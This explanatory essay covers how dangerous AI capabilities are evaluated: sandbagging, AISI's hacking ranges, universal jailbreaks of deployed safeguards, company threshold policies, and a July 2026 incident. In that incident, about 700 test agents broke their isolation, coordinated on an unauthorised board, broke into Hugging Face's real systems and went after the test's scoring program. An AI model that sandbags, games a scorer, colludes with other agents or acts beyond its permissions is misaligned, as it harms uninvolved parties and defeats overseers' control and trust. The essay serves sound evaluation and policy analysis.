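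To address sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, evaluators can make tests more realistic, read the model's reasoning for signs of this, or train it further on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. None of these methods can prove that a model is trying its best. Awareness of a test isn't evidence of sandbagging, since a model can recognise a test and still do its best. A success is easier to interpret than a failure, provided the model didn't cheat, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks.

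### AISI's simulated networks

AISI, a British government body set up in 2023, often gets access to models before their release. It tests hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. *The Last Ones* is a range that requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. *Cooling Tower* simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and *Zero Energy* is AISI's newest and hardest range. The results for each model were:

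| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first three results come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). GPT-5.5's three successes in ten runs match the 30% in the example of repeated attempts, but ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts could be from 29% to over 99%. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could also be due to chance.

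The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models on Zero Energy could not plausibly be due to chance. Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out a true success rate below about 78%. If AISI also ran Sol 12 times, its failure in every run rules out a rate above about 22%. Vishal Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so only 11 of its runs count.

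AISI and the security company SpecterOps took five months to build the Zero Energy range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike *The Last Ones*, the range has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models began without login details and had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator for the part of the network that held research. They formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

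The five-hour figure in that headline came from the fastest of 12 runs. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median run of 42.6 hours, but at $429 a criminal gang could still easily afford it.

The range had automated protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack. A watchful team would have plenty of time to react to an attacker who takes 15 hours. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well with the simulation. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most companies rely on cloud services. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*,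 cautioned that the results don't prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

A configuration error made the test easier than AISI had intended by letting the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is fair for attacks that start inside such a network, since a better harness or a human guide could improve the results. But the models never had to break in from outside, so the results don't set a floor for attacks that start there. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

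### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of hype

In spring 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was finding serious software vulnerabilities, which attackers can use to break into systems. It restricted access to the model rather than releasing it publicly. Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, suspected that this was a sales technique. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes him as saying that "fear-based marketing" is probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in a few trusted hands. He compared such marketing to announcing a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million.

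Altman's suspicion doesn't show that the claim was false, and as a competitor he had a motive to voice it. AISI's tests are better evidence than either company's statements. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, so it could carry out a long attack without help. But that test range had an attack route built into it, so the result doesn't show how many unknown flaws the model could find in real software.

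To judge what a model's reports of software flaws show about safety, outsiders would need the software's maintainers to confirm the flaws and say how serious they were. They would also need to know how many reports were wrong and whether an older or cheaper model could find the same flaws. If 19 of every 20 reports are false, for example, maintainers may spend more time on the reports than the real flaws are worth. False reports might matter less to an attacker who can test each one automatically.

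The dispute over whether the capability existed soon mattered less because OpenAI had a similar model. GPT-5.5 completed the same range three times in ten, and OpenAI released it to the public with safeguards that blocked dangerous requests. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for bypassing those safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though he added that it might well be.

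Safeguards have become harder to defeat. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) that AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but several hours for a later generation of models. They still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. That much expert work is a real obstacle to a casual user but a small one to a state, and once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, later attackers can use it without repeating the work.

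Companies can also search for jailbreaks themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system to attack its biological-weapons safeguards, and had met its goal of matching or beating everything that participants in its reward schemes found. Anthropic made that comparison itself, and the result doesn't show how well the safeguards would withstand a method that neither the system nor the participants had found.

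### How companies decide that a model has crossed a threshold

AI companies publish safety policies that name levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each level calls for. OpenAI's policy has a "High" level for hacking and a "Critical" level above it. On 7 August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first Critical model, as *Path to Astra* describes. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

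The phrase "cannot rule out" means that a company needs evidence that a model is safe, not just a lack of evidence that it is dangerous. This makes sense when a few failed runs can't exclude a high success rate, but a company that follows it strictly will sometimes restrict a harmless model. In this case, AISI's tests three months later supported the precaution.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for the speed of its own research is for the company's models to improve at twice their baseline pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and a continuation of the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further. Doubling the pace only by hiring more people wouldn't meet the threshold, nor would a doubling of researchers' productivity by itself.

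METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before put the company close to this line. Published statements about the threshold changed quickly between August and November:

- August: Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two.
- 2 November: an amended prospectus for its share offering said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
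- 5 November: METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.
- 9 November: Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.
- 10 November: a further amendment to the prospectus said that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

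The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress. Researchers at METR also disagreed about the timing. Most of those working on the question at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models hadn't crossed the threshold. But their colleague Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, read METR's main report and thought the threshold "has already been crossed".

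Anthropic's policy reasonably allows a decision based on expectations. Benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the research has produced a model, so a company that waits for them will act late. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment. It is also hard to judge Anthropic's claims by its motives, because a claim of fast progress may attract investors, but companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

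Anthropic doesn't have to stop when it crosses the threshold, but its policy calls for closer records of AI development, security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemned the company for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

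On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further measures. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It has also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 extra employees are moving to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

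A 14-day wait is short compared with the time it takes to assess a model. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry but not within the 14 days his own company adopted. Older models can also keep helping with research during the wait, so it will slow progress by less than two weeks per model. It does stop a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and the company can use the two weeks for safety tests.

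### What agents did at Hugging Face

Capability tests measure what a system can do when asked. In December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its tests of the skills needed for self-replication (a model copying itself to other computers) had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI thought models were still unlikely to succeed in the real world and had no evidence of any model trying to replicate unprompted. A higher score on those tests would show that a model was better able to copy itself, but not that it was more likely to try.

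An incident in July 2026 provided evidence of the second kind. While OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large group of agents, the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim.

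No score for hacking ability would have predicted this incident, because an equally capable group of agents that kept to its assigned targets would have got the same score. The incident also showed that the isolation between agents had failed, which reflects OpenAI's precautions rather than the models.

The figure of 700 shows that the behaviour wasn't confined to one faulty agent. But the agents were in contact, so their decisions weren't independent, and the incident is closer to one event than to 700 for estimating how often such attacks happen. Nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many similar groups OpenAI had run without trouble. The agents also had instructions to hack something, and they focused on a scoring program, which ordinary customers' work doesn't have. The incident is strong evidence that current agents can cause real damage that nobody intended, but much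 weaker evidence about agents used for accounting or web design.

Companies could report how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary work, along with the total number of tasks. Near misses would be especially informative because serious incidents are too rare to give a reliable rate.

### What a careful assessment includes

No single test can establish that a model is safe, so an assessment has to combine several kinds of evidence. The Zero Energy test, which is unusually well documented, provides some of them but leaves others out:

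| Part of a safety assessment | What Zero Energy provides |
|---|---|
| A stated threat: who could do what harm, and to whom | An attacker inside a company network takes over its research systems |
| Best-effort elicitation | Large budgets, though a better harness might do more |
| Uplift for human users | Not measured |
| Safeguards tested as deployed | Safeguards switched off |
| Outside access | A government institute ran the tests |
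| Published uncertainty | Costs, number of runs, setup errors and other caveats |

The stated threat determines which other parts of a safety assessment matter most. For misuse by criminals, the assessment needs to cover how much the model would help them and what safeguards are in place. For AI agents that exceed their instructions, it needs evidence of how they behave over long periods and whether monitoring would catch them. A hacking score is relevant to both threats but isn't enough to assess either.

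Uplift also depends on which part of a harmful project the test covers. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI models as with the internet alone. But writing a plan is only one stage, and in the separate trial of novices in a laboratory, AI's effect on completing the work was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Reporting only the planning result would make the danger look larger, while reporting only the laboratory result might understate it.

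Outsiders need access to the company's argument as well as its model. In May 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). A reader who saw only the shared verdict would have missed this weakness, and the same argument might have led to a wrong answer about the next model.

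### False alarms and missed dangers

A precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. For example, if delaying a model costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 2%. Much of the disagreement about safety comes from different estimates of the loss and the cost of the precaution, which people often leave unstated while they argue about the probability.

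People who worry more about false alarms point out that restrictions also harm people, because a model that finds vulnerabilities can help defenders fix them. Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that this number is typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reportedly had no access to it. Altman's remark about trusted hands adds a political objection, since every alarm can justify giving a few companies more control. And if the imagined loss is large enough, any precaution can look worthwhile, even when the evidence is weak.

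Those who worry more about missed dangers reply that capabilities are advancing faster than the tests. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised that to every 4.7 months, and the next models improved faster than that trend. Amodei argues that voluntary promises aren't enough, because one careless company could put everyone at risk. He wants governments to require independent testing and to have the power to block a release. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

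How well each side's argument applies depends on the precaution. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, keep tested backups and disconnect old systems that they can't protect. These steps also help against human hackers, so little would be lost if the fears about AI proved exaggerated. The public would lose much more if a useful model were withheld for months, so that decision needs better evidence. The evidence needed also depends on how easily a decision can be reversed. A company can lift a restriction or add a safeguard in a day, but it can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. Ten failed runs are therefore a much weaker basis for an open release than for a trial with a few hundred customers.
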